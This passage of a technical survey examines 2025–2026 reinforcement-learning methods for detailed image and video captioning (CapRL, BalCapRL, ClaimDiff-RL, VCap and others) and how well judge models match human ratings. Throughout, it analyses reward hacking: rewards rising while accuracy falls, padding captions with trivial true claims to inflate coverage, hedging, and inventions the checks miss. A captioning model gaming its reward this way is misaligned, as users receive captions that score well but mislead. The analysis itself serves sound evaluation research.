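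As expected, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CCCaption* that late in training the reward kept rising while the correctness of the captions, as scored by a judge model, fell markedly. They attribute this to invented details that the questions don't cover.

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports factuality (the share of a caption's claims that are correct) and coverage separately for images. Its image captioner has the same Prism scores as CapRL-3B on all 11 tests, so it is probably the same model. Factuality went from 79.3 to 80.5, and coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. By these measures, the captions omitted much less, and a typical claim was no less reliable.

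The number of false claims can still rise because the captions are longer. If a caption goes from 10 claims to 30 at these rates, the false ones increase from about two to about six. Whether that counts as more hallucination depends on whether one measures the share of claims that are false or the number of false claims per caption. *ClaimDiff-RL* found the reverse for rewards that give a caption one overall score, where hallucination fell partly because captions left more out.

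### Video

For video, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about 20,000 clips, most of them under 30 seconds long. Some questions are about what is in the scene, and others are about when something happens, such as when a man first opens a blue door. One of two additional rewards is for format. Half of it depends on the share of timestamps that are valid, and half on whether they are in chronological order. Made-up times can earn the full format reward, so only the questions test whether the times are true.

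The other reward is for length. It is constant up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. Without it, captions grew during training until more than 30% of them hit the output limit. The reward stops captions from growing that long, but it does not penalize an extra sentence in a caption of ordinary length.

Yang and colleagues train on images before video, so that the model learns to describe a scene before it has to follow events. Compared with training on video alone, this raised the average on three video tests from 25.0 to 26.1 and on five image tests from 49.3 to 50.3. The final model's average on the video version of Prism was 47.5, up from 41.2. A Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters averaged 46.0. The final model's score for locating events in time rose from 10.4 to 21.4.

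Precision fell on all three measures where Yang and colleagues report it. Both precision and recall here compare the caption with a reference description.

| Test | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 89.4 → 82.3 | 33.4 → 45.4 |
| CaReBench, actions | 81.5 → 70.5 | 23.9 → 40.6 |
| CaReBench, objects | 80.3 → 70.6 | 29.9 → 54.8 |

Yang and colleagues explain that longer captions contain true details that the references lack, but they also acknowledge minor errors and "occasional hallucinations". The drop therefore overstates the increase in false statements by an unknown amount. To reduce this problem, they had Gemini-3-Flash write denser references for Dream-1K and relaxed the matching for plausible details, which may also let plausible inventions pass. Gemini-3-Flash also helped write the training questions, so its references may favour the kinds of detail the trained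 model had learned to include.

A model can cover more of the reference captions without losing precision. At the same precision, the 235-billion-parameter model covered more of the Dream-1K references than the untrained 4B model (39.5% against 33.4%), but less than the trained model.

### Apple's comparison

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, used three benchmarks to test several captioners trained from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. CaptionQA measures how well a text model can answer questions from the caption. DCScore combines the precision of a caption's claims with their coverage of a reference. In CapArena, a judge model compares the caption with another model's, and scores run from −100 (all comparisons lost) to 100 (all won). DCScore and CapArena both rank whole models much as people do. RubiCap, another method, has a language model write a checklist for each image,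 based on what several strong models agree on but the captioner missed.

| Model | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL-3B | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap-3B | 71.1 | 43.0 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL-3B | 75.0 | 50.8 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL-3B gained most on CaptionQA, the benchmark closest to its own reward, and its captions were three times as long as the base model's. The rise in DCScore could come entirely from coverage, so it is no evidence of less hallucination. Ye and colleagues do not report precision by itself for any of the models, even in the appendix. They do report a combined score for precision, coverage and language quality, on which CapRL-3B reached 47.4 and the base model 46.2. (Their table gives the difference as −1.2, with the wrong sign.)

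The appendix also includes sample captions. For a photograph of a carved pumpkin at night, the base model wrongly stated that the mouth was not visible. CapRL-3B mentioned the open mouth, but it also described red hair made of paper or cardboard and a small piece of paper with the number 4, neither of which is in the detailed human description. For a statue with a bird on its head, CapRL-3B described a stone hand as the gloved hand of a gardener, and BalCapRL-3B also described the hand as gloved. The developers of a competing method chose these two pictures, but CapRL's questions would seldom catch errors of this kind.

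The fall on CapArena is less certain. When Tang and colleagues ran the same benchmark with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge and three opposing models, CapRL-3B scored 17.6 and its base model scored −6.9, so the result evidently depends on the judge or the opponents. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) also reports CapArena comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On two sets of images, RubiCap-3B had a higher win rate than every other method compared, including CapRL-3B, which matches the order of those two models in the table.

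### BalCapRL's three rewards

Ye and colleagues' own method gives each caption three scores. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, splits the caption into atomic claims and compares them with a reference caption written by GPT-5-mini. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are true and that a person could point to in the image, which rules out claims like "adds depth to the composition". Coverage is the share of the reference's claims that the caption includes. The language score averages ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence.

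Ordinary GRPO would add the three scores and then normalize the total within each group of captions. Ye and colleagues normalize each score separately before adding them, a method they adapted from earlier work and call c-GDPO. A made-up group of four captions with two equally weighted scores shows the difference.

| Precision | Coverage | Sum | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, normalize first |
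|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.90 | +1.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | +0.90 | +0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.51 | −2.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.30 | +0.37 |

The top two captions have the same sum, so ordinary GRPO reinforces them equally, although one is more accurate and the other more complete. Coverage also varies more than precision in this group, so it dominates the sum. Normalizing each score before adding them puts both on the same scale, which raises the advantages of the more accurate captions. (A final step, omitted here, rescales the advantages over the whole batch.) As with GRPO earlier, the drawback is that if all the captions are about equally precise, small errors by the judge can count as much as real differences in coverage.

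A length gate sets the language score to zero unless the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. It has a lower limit because short captions can achieve high precision. When Ye and colleagues removed the lower limit and allowed up to three times the reference length, captions shrank to 80 tokens and DCScore fell to 39.4. With the lower limit in place, raising the upper limit from two to three times lengthened the average caption from 203 to 313 tokens. DCScore rose from 52.0 to 54.0, but CapArena fell from −19.0 to −62.7.

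They also removed other parts of the method, this time with equal weights for the three scores.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Sum before normalizing | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| No precision score | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No coverage score | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
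| Precision without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

Summing first left the model worse on all three benchmarks than it was before training. The experiment does not show whether better-chosen weights would have prevented this. Without the language score, the model became like CapRL-3B, writing long captions that did well on questions and badly in the arena. Without the pointing rule, it filled its captions with remarks about mood and composition, which are hard to show to be false.

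Removing the precision score from the reward lowered DCScore below the base model's 43.3. The reward still included coverage, so the drop presumably came from less accurate captions. CapArena hardly changed, so a judge that compares whole captions can evidently miss a loss of accuracy that counting claims detects. Small differences on CapArena mean little in any case, because the paper reports scores of −12.0 and −19.0 in two experiments with what seem to be the same settings.

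For the BalCapRL-3B model in the main comparison, Ye and colleagues gave precision a weight of 0.1 and the other two scores 0.3 each. This improved the CapArena score from −12.0 to −3.8 and lowered DCScore from 52.0 to 50.8. The published model is therefore tuned more for coverage and style than for accuracy. Without separate precision figures, we can't tell from its higher DCScore whether it hallucinates less than the base model.

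## 2026: checking a caption claim by claim

CapRL's questions leave most of a long caption unchecked. A more direct approach splits the caption into atomic claims (the smallest statements that can be checked separately), compares each with the image, and turns the counts of true and false claims into a reward. RLAIF-V used such counts in 2024 to choose its preference pairs, and BalCapRL's precision score also uses them. Counting only false claims would favour short captions, so the rewards below also penalize omissions. With the best of these rewards, image captions covered more and had a smaller share of false claims. Video captions also covered more, but the added details were less reliable.

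### Two methods from 2025

*Painting with Words* (2025) introduced the FEEDQUILL training method and the DCScore metric. According to *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), FEEDQUILL splits responses into atomic units and trains on preferences that depend on factual precision and length. In one example, the trained model identifies two phones as a Blackberry and a flip phone, while LLaVA-OneVision calls each a "cell phone".

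*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to correct its own captions. The model writes a caption, then writes a second version when instructed to improve it. A parser extracts the objects, attributes and relations from both versions and from a reference caption, which GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. The reward rises when the model adds a detail that matches the reference or removes one that does not, and falls when it adds a detail that does not match or removes one that does. The calculation does not use the image, so a true detail missing from the reference can count as a mistake.

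The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-7B's corrected captions on 500 new images. Unlike the reward, the test accepts correct objects missing from the reference, because people had checked a longer list of objects for each image.

| Training | Object precision (%) | Object recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 56.1 |
| Next word, on the corrected references | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, no penalty for mistakes | 77.5 | 67.6 |
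| Plus reinforcement learning, full reward | 80.2 | 66.0 |

Without the penalty, the model covered more but was less accurate. With the penalty, recall was almost four points higher than with next-word training, and precision was nearly the same. The full method therefore reduced omissions but not hallucination, and the original model was still the most precise.

### CCCaption

Tang and colleagues reward captions for completeness and correctness. Their completeness reward works like CapRL's, except that four vision-language models write the questions, to cover more of the image. For correctness, they split the caption into short statements, and a judge model rates each one against the image. The total reward is 0.05 times completeness plus 0.95 times correctness. Answering one more of five questions therefore adds 0.01, while turning one of five statements from completely wrong to completely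 right adds 0.19. They weight correctness so much more heavily because hallucinations are sparse.

The correctness check is rather weak. It covers at most five statements per caption, so in a long caption either most claims go unchecked or each statement has to contain several. The judge, Qwen3-VL-2B, is also the model being trained, so it may misread a picture in the same way as the captioner. Its instructions are also odd. Tang, Wang and colleagues print the examples given to the judge in *Supplementary Materials for "CCCaption"*. For a picture of a brown dog running on grass, "a small brown dog ran freely across the grass" gets 1 out of 5, the same score as a description of a white cat sitting on the floor.

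On a separate hallucination test, where higher is better, the average over nine sets of images rose from 70.19 to 70.57. Scores fell slightly on HallusionBench and MME, another visual benchmark. The captions' usefulness for answering questions rose more, from 50.05 to 52.80. These results are better evidence that the captions omit less than that they hallucinate less. Still, CapRL-3B scored 0.86 points below its base model on the same hallucination test, so the correctness reward may have prevented a decline.

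Training on only one reward sometimes improved one measure but worsened the other. On OCRBench, whose images contain text, the correctness reward alone improved the hallucination score from 82.3 to 83.6 but cut question-answering accuracy from 50.2% to 40.5%. With both rewards, the figures were 83.1 and 55.3%. On ChartQA, however, either reward alone improved both measures.

### ClaimDiff-RL

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) has a judge model compare the caption with a reference caption of the same image. The judge lists the differences between them, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs, and checks each against the image to decide whether one caption, both or neither is right. It then names any error in either caption and grades its severity. False statements get the highest grade, with a default weight of 1.6, followed by missing or incomplete details at 1.25 and errors of style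 at 1.

Let $D$ be the number of differences, and let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the weighted error totals of the model's caption and the reference. The method has two versions of the reward, called relative and actor-only:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2 \times 1.6\, D}, \qquad R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\, D}.$$

Suppose the judge finds four differences. The model's caption has one false claim and one omission, so $E_A = 2.85$, and the reference has one false claim, so $E_B = 1.6$. The relative reward is $0.5 - 1.25/12.8 \approx 0.40$, and the actor-only reward is $1 - 2.85/6.4 \approx 0.55$. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because otherwise a vague caption could earn the maximum just by not disagreeing with the reference.

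The relative and actor-only rewards encourage different amounts of detail. Suppose the model adds a detail that the reference lacks and that is true with probability $q$. If the detail is true, the judge penalizes the reference for an omission (1.25). If it is false, the judge penalizes the model for a false claim (1.6). When the two captions are otherwise equally good, adding the detail raises the expected relative reward if $1.25q > 1.6(1-q)$, or $q$ > 56%. Under the actor-only reward, $q$ has to exceed the caption's current reward, so a caption at 0.8 gains only from details that are more than 80% likely to be true. The same rule applies to $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$, but the actor-only reward does not lead to the same collapse in coverage because it also penalizes leaving out facts that the reference contains.

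A model might also avoid errors by hedging. The judge is instructed to count "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error when the image is clear. A program also counts hedging phrases, allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$ for each extra one. A 200-word caption with five such phrases has three too many and keeps 74% of its reward. In a test with the relative reward, removing this penalty raised the rate of hedging phrases from 0.89 to 1.75 per hundred words. The penalty hardly affected hallucination (1.52 false claims per caption with it and 1.60 without). The list of phrases includes "hard to tell", so a model can lose reward for admitting real uncertainty, behavior that the rewards for declining to answer were meant to encourage.

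### What whole-caption scores did

The researchers took a Qwen3-VL-32B model that had already been through next-word training on long captions and trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images. For comparison, they trained the same model on whole-caption scores, where the judge rates each caption from 0 to 10, with or without a reference caption to compare it to.

With the whole-caption scores, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. These effects were strongest without a reference. The training reward rose rapidly, so the model had found an easy way to get high scores from the judge. With the relative reward, captions stayed longest and omissions stayed low. With the actor-only reward, hallucinations fell steadily without a large rise in omissions. The paper shows these trends only as curves, but its F1 scores on CAPability, a public captioning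 benchmark, are consistent with them. The average covers nine categories.

| Reward | Objects | Counts | Positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (next-word training only) | 81.2 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 69.5 |
| Whole caption, with reference | 79.8 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 67.9 |
| Whole caption, no reference | 74.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 65.8 |
| Relative | 82.8 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 71.5 |
| Actor-only | 79.5 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 69.3 |

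The instructions for the whole-caption scores told the judge to consider coverage, but also to "penalize hallucination more than omission". A different instruction might have shortened the captions less. But a developer cannot measure from a single score how the judge weighs hallucination against omission. Claim-level rewards make those weights explicit. The researchers varied the weights for the relative reward and counted errors per caption on 160 test images.

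| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Equal weights penalize omitting a fact in the reference as much as getting it wrong, so training does little to discourage guessing. Moving from equal weights to the strongest ones removed 0.86 false claims per caption and added 0.43 omissions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the caption is used. A person who relies on it to read a medicine label would probably accept the omissions.

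### One model in four roles

Gemini-3-Pro-Preview generated the references and the two million captions used for next-word training, assigned the rewards, and scored the results on the 160 images. If Gemini misidentifies a ceramic vase as glass, it may write "glass" in the reference and mark the word correct in the model's caption during both training and testing. The model could then learn Gemini's mistakes without any increase in measured hallucination.

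People wrote the reference captions for the 160 test images, which solves part of this problem because the count of missing facts depends on what a person chose to mention rather than what Gemini noticed. The human captions also help Gemini find errors. When Gemini judged the same model's captions without these references, it found 0.97 false claims per caption instead of 1.52, and 0.44 omissions instead of 0.80.

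But Gemini still decides whether a claim is false, and unclear cases don't count as hallucinations. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and found 87% correct. The audit covered only errors Gemini had reported, so it doesn't measure how many Gemini missed.

The comparison between rewards is more reliable than the absolute counts. Gemini also gave the whole-caption scores, so learning its general preferences would have helped all the trained models. However, the test may favour the models trained on the claim-level reward, because it lists differences from a reference, much as that reward does. The CAPability results are a useful check because that benchmark was not part of the training.

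### VCap

Lu and colleagues also use a reference to find possible errors and the image to check them. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on about 29,000 images. The same model wrote the references before training, so the method does not need a stronger model. A judge model looks for facts in the reference that the caption leaves out, and for claims in the caption that conflict with the reference. It counts each one as an error only if the image confirms that it is an error.

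Lu and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this reward. Suppose the image contains $N$ facts, the reference states $m$ of them, and the caption states $c$ correct facts and makes $e$ errors. If all of these are random draws from the $N$ facts, the probability that the caption covers everything in the reference is

$$P_{\text{comp}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{c-i}{N-i},$$

and the probability that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference, so that all of them escape, is

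$$P_{\text{corr}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}.$$

Take an image with 20 facts and a reference with 5. A caption with 10 correct facts covers the whole reference with probability

$$\frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6}{20 \cdot 19 \cdot 18 \cdot 17 \cdot 16} \approx 0.016.$$

With 15 correct facts, the probability is 0.194. A caption with three errors escapes detection with probability $\frac{15}{20} \cdot \frac{14}{19} \cdot \frac{13}{18} \approx 0.40$, and a caption with one error does so with probability 0.75. A model that maximizes these probabilities should therefore state more correct facts and make fewer errors. Both probabilities reach 1 only when the caption covers all 20 facts without an error. This holds for a reference of any size. Lu and colleagues conclude that a weak reference slows training but does not limit how good the captions can become.

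That conclusion depends on the facts being drawn at random, which is doubtful because people and models mention the most obvious things first. With random draws, a caption with only five correct facts would match a five-fact reference once in 15,504 cases. If both name the same five obvious things, the caption matches every time, and the other 15 facts no longer affect the reward. This is quite likely here, since the references come from the model that Lu and colleagues then train.

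The formula also treats an error as a wrong version of one of the 20 facts, such as calling a silver truck blue. An invented cat is not a version of any of them. If the reference does not mention a cat, the two captions do not conflict, so the invention can go undetected however many facts the reference contains. The judge is also instructed to look for objects that are not in the image, which the formula does not cover. It then scores correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. The reward used in practice therefore combines three overall scores given after a search for errors, rather than an exact count of claims.

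### What VCap improved

After the first round of training, Lu and colleagues used the trained model to write new references, then trained the original model again with those. They also repeated the first round with parts of the reward removed. In the table, factuality and coverage come from the CapMAS benchmark, and precision and recall come from DeCapBench, which *Painting with Words* introduced.

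| Training | Factuality | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.25 | 71.30 | 82.73 | 55.61 |
| First round | 81.48 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
| Second round | 86.42 | 74.18 | 86.42 | 60.92 |
| First round, judge without reference | 76.27 | 70.24 | 85.80 | 53.24 |
| First round, judge without image | 81.37 | 73.77 | 86.87 | 56.45 |
| First round, no correctness score | 76.03 | 73.34 | 86.96 | 58.64 |
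| First round, no completeness score | 80.98 | 72.94 | 87.91 | 55.26 |

Factuality and coverage both rose, so the model did not become more accurate by leaving things out. The second round raised factuality by another five points, but precision on the other benchmark fell slightly.

The gain in factuality disappeared when the judge had no reference caption, which supports Lu and colleagues' view that a judge needs help to find errors in a long caption. But factuality hardly changed when the judge had no image and could only compare two texts, although the image mattered more for recall. Much of the gain in factuality may therefore come from consistency, because the reference will often contradict a detail that the model invents only occasionally. A judge without the image would miss a mistake that the model makes every time, as would the reward for agreement between video summaries.

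Training the original model on its own best captions did not produce these gains. Lu and colleagues had the model write eight captions per image, kept the one with the highest VCap reward, and trained the model on the selected captions with next-word prediction. Factuality rose only to 77.0, and precision fell from 82.7 to 81.0.

The share of false claims on CapMAS fell from about 24% to 14%, but the number of false claims per caption still rose if captions now contain more than 1.75 times as many claims. This is possible, because in the paper's worked example the second-round caption is more than twice as long as the original model's. That caption describes three pedestrians and then "a single pedestrian" further to the right, which suggests a fourth, although the picture shows only three.

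### The human evaluation

Lu and colleagues compared the second-round model with four much larger ones on 500 images. For each caption, a judge model listed possible omissions and false claims, using the other four captions of the same image as references, and annotators checked the list. These averages per caption are the confirmed totals divided by 500.

| Model | False claims | Omissions | Words |
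|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 0.99 | 8.3 | 1,511 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.88 | 8.6 | 497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.15 | 13.9 | 446 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.99 | 16.0 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.19 | 19.5 | 351 |

The annotators also gave VCap the best average rank. This is a strong result for a model with eight billion parameters, and it is based on human checks. However, the procedure favours long captions. The other models' captions had to match VCap's 1,511 words, while VCap's only had to match texts about a third as long or shorter. The judge is also less likely to list a false detail in VCap's caption if it concerns something that no other caption mentions. The evaluation did not include the original Qwen3-VL-8B, so it does not measure how much the training changed hallucination.

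Lu and colleagues also used the same 500 images to test the reward. For each pair of models, they checked whether the reward and the annotators ranked the two captions in the same order. The reward and the annotators agreed 61.1% of the time on average, from 49.3% for Seed against Gemini to 71.7% for VCap against GPT-5.4. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random choices, but they counted ties as agreement, so the true chance level may be higher. In training, the reward also has to rank captions that one model wrote for the same image, which usually differ less than captions by different models. A noisy reward can still improve a model because random errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, although consistent errors do not.

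### Claim-level rewards for video

For video, Lu and colleagues trained a separate model on about 13,000 YouTube videos. The judge scores the description of the whole video, and a smaller part of the reward comes from a description of one randomly chosen segment. In the main test, VCapsBench, an evaluator answers questions from the caption.

| Model | Correct (%) | Covered (%) | Incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
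| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.28 | 71.73 | 11.77 |
| VCap, second round | 72.15 | 83.57 | 13.67 |

The last column gives the share of covered questions that the caption answers wrongly. For the original model, $(71.73 - 63.28)/71.73$ is 11.8%, and the same calculation reproduces the published values for the other models. Lu and colleagues attribute the rise in this column to the larger number of details, each of which is another chance to be wrong, but extra details raise the share only if they are less reliable than the rest. Out of 100 questions, the trained model's captions covered about 12 more and answered three more wrongly. If the earlier answers stayed the same, about a quarter of the new ones were wrong.

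The correctness score did not prevent this. After the first round, 14.0% of covered questions had wrong answers, compared with 13.2% when Lu and colleagues removed that score from the reward. The difference is small, and coverage was also lower without the score, but these results provide no evidence that the score reduced errors on video.

*RefCaptioner* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B to describe a video and to mark which phrases match a set of supplied images. The factual part of its reward multiplies coverage by a discount for errors:

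$$R_{\text{cap}} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \lambda \times \text{error rate}).$$

A judge model measures coverage against a list of key points and errors against a set of questions. Questions that the caption leaves unanswered do not count as errors, because the coverage term already penalizes omissions. If $\lambda$ is 1, a caption that covers 60% of the key points with a 10% error rate gets a reward of 0.54, and a caption that covers 40% with no errors gets 0.40. Because the two terms are multiplied, a very short caption gets a low reward even if it has no errors. As with CapRL, though, the reward does not penalize invented details that none of the questions address.

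After next-word training and reinforcement learning, the captions covered 88.2% of key points on the paper's own benchmark, up from 82.5%. They covered 83.7% of the test questions, up from 81.4%, and supported correct answers to 68.6%, up from 67.0%. If both figures are shares of all the questions, about 18% of the covered questions had wrong answers both before and after training, so the answers were no more reliable even though the captions omitted less.

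## Whether automatic judges agree with people, and what models exploit

Most recent rewards and most reported drops in hallucination depend on a judge model. If the judge misses a false detail, both the training reward and the test score can rise without the captions becoming more accurate. The best judges rank captioning models almost as people do, but they often disagree with people about which of two captions is better, which is the kind of decision training relies on.

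### Ranking models and comparing captions

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 human votes, each between two detailed captions of the same photograph. The captions came from 14 models and from people. The annotators were graduate students, including four of the authors. They first tried to rate single captions from 1 to 5, but their ratings were too inconsistent, so they compared pairs instead. They were told to penalize hallucinations strictly and not to favour longer captions.

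Cheng and colleagues then checked how often automatic methods made the same choice as people. Ties count as a third outcome, so random choices would match less than half the time. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

| Method | All pairs (%) | Pairs from similar models (%) | Model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68.3 | 62.0 | |
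| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 55.7 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with a human caption | 62.7 | 56.0 | 0.94 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 58.5 | 52.1 | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6 | 53.0 | 0.79 |
| CIDEr | 38.4 | 38.7 | −0.28 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5 | 35.5 | −0.57 |

GPT-4o ranked the models almost as people did, but on individual pairs of captions it agreed with people only about four percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer caption. People disagreed with each other on nearly a third of the pairs, so no judge could have come close to 100% agreement. CIDEr and CLIPScore, which have both been used as rewards for short captions, tended to rank the models in the wrong order on these long ones.

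A judge can rank models reliably even if its decisions on single images are unreliable, because random errors cancel out over many images. Suppose model A writes the better caption for 60% of images, and a judge picks the better caption 63% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge then chooses A for $0.6 \times 0.63 + 0.4 \times 0.37 = 52.6\%$ of images. Over 600 images, the number in CapArena's automatic version, it ranks A first about 90% of the time.

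Consistent errors don't cancel. Suppose another judge is biased toward B's style, so it is right 55% of the time when A's caption is better and 75% of the time when B's is. It also picks the better caption 63% of the time overall. But it chooses A for only $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 43\%$ of images, even though A's caption is better for 60% of them, so it almost always ranks B first.

GRPO depends on the judge's individual judgments, because it compares captions that one model wrote for the same image. These captions are often very similar, and GPT-4o agreed with people least when comparing models of similar quality. Even VCap's reward, which improved captions, matched people's choices on only 61.1% of pairs. If a judge consistently overrates some feature, the model learns to produce more of it, so a high correlation with people on model rankings doesn't show that the judge is a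 safe reward.

The correlation was also measured on 14 existing models. A model trained to score well with an automatic judge may write captions unlike theirs, and the judge may rank that model less accurately. The conflicting CapArena results for CapRL-3B suggest that rankings of such models can be unstable.

### How well DCScore matches human ratings

*Painting with Words* compared DCScore, which splits captions into claims, with human judgments of both single captions and whole models. Annotators rated 500 captions from different models. (The paper gives the number of annotators as "X", evidently a placeholder.) DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with their ratings, compared with 0.42 for the next best metric and 0.05 for CIDEr. DCScore therefore accounts for about 44% of the variation in the ratings. For whole models, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between DCScore and public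 votes on 13 models' image descriptions. As with CapArena, the agreement is much better for models than for single captions.

The correlation depended on the quality of the reference captions. It was 0.55 with short COCO-style references and 0.65 with detailed references written by GPT-4o, almost as high as with human-written references.

DCScore's coverage term has a weakness that a trained model could exploit. If the reference contains $O$ claims, the caption matches $Q$ of them, and the caption makes $E$ further claims that are true, then

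$$\text{coverage} = \frac{Q + E}{O + E}.$$

A caption that matches 10 of 20 reference claims has coverage of 0.5. If it adds 20 true but trivial statements, such as that the sky is above the trees, coverage rises to $30/40 = 0.75$, although the caption still omits the same ten facts. Precision also rises if any of the original claims were false. The human ratings are evidence of whether this matters in practice only if some of the rated captions were padded this way.

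### Detecting hallucinations

Neither validation tests hallucination detection separately, because the annotators gave one overall vote or rating. Benchmarks of judge models come closer to doing so. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* from pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, including 749 pairs that test hallucination. They kept only hallucination pairs that four small models had all misjudged, then checked the labels by hand.

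On these pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the better answer 72.5% of the time, GPT-4o 67.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55.0%. GPT-4o-mini, which later scored captions for BalCapRL's rewards, reached 34.5%. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 19.1%, but it was one of the four models used to select the pairs, so its score was bound to be low. On randomly chosen pairs, Gemini models scored above 95%. The benchmark therefore measures performance on hard cases, which are rare in ordinary data. They may be more common in reinforcement learning, because training makes a model produce more of the outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly.

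Li and colleagues also found that asking a judge repeatedly and taking the majority decision doesn't reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but with five votes instead of one, Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6. Consistent errors would produce such losses, because if a judge is wrong about a pair 70% of the time, the majority of five votes will be wrong about 84% of the time.

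They conclude that judges fail mainly at perception, because error rates were higher on whether objects were present than on reasoning. That comparison is unfair because they chose perception pairs that small models found difficult but did not filter the reasoning pairs this way.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) includes 623 pairs of long responses, about two thirds of them image captions, in which people considered one response correct and the other incorrect. Although the pairs were not selected because judges got them wrong, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct response only 63% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same judges were right 86% to 87% of the time on short answers to visual questions, so errors in long captions are evidently much harder to find than errors in short answers.

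Judging responses is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as an error. In pilot tests, all three annotators agreed on whether a response was correct only 61% of the time. Some had marked debatable points as errors, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After Yasunaga and colleagues told them to consider only major errors and omissions, the rate rose to 75%. A major omission also makes a response incorrect here, so the 63% measures more than hallucination detection.

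### When the judge recognizes the error but ignores it

A judge can miss a false detail in a response even when it perceives the image correctly. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct responses and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the text fluent and the reasoning intact. They asked judges to choose between the original and altered responses, and separately asked them about that detail directly.

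Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct response in 30.5% of cases, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model made for judging, failed in 23.5%. In more than half of these errors (54% and 60%), the judge still answered the direct question correctly. When the altered response also contained bad reasoning, both judges were right more than 80% of the time, so they seem to have relied heavily on how plausible the text was.

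This helps explain why checking claims one at a time worked much better than giving overall scores in RLAIF-V. A question such as "Is the cup red?" tests only the judge's perception, but to give an overall score, the judge must also notice the claim and compare it with the image.

Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge with GRPO to rank three responses: the correct one, one with a false visual detail, and one with both a false detail and bad reasoning. Its error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. The training examples were altered in the same ways as the test examples, so the improvement may be smaller for errors that captioning models make on their own.

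Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges, including leading models of late 2025, by removing the evidence. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, first with the correct image and then with a black image or an unrelated one. If the score went from $y$ to $\hat{y}$, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1},$$

averaged over the responses with $y > 1$. It is 1 if the score always falls to the minimum and 0 if it never falls. In the table, the Qwen3-VL model is the version that reasons before answering.

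| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 |

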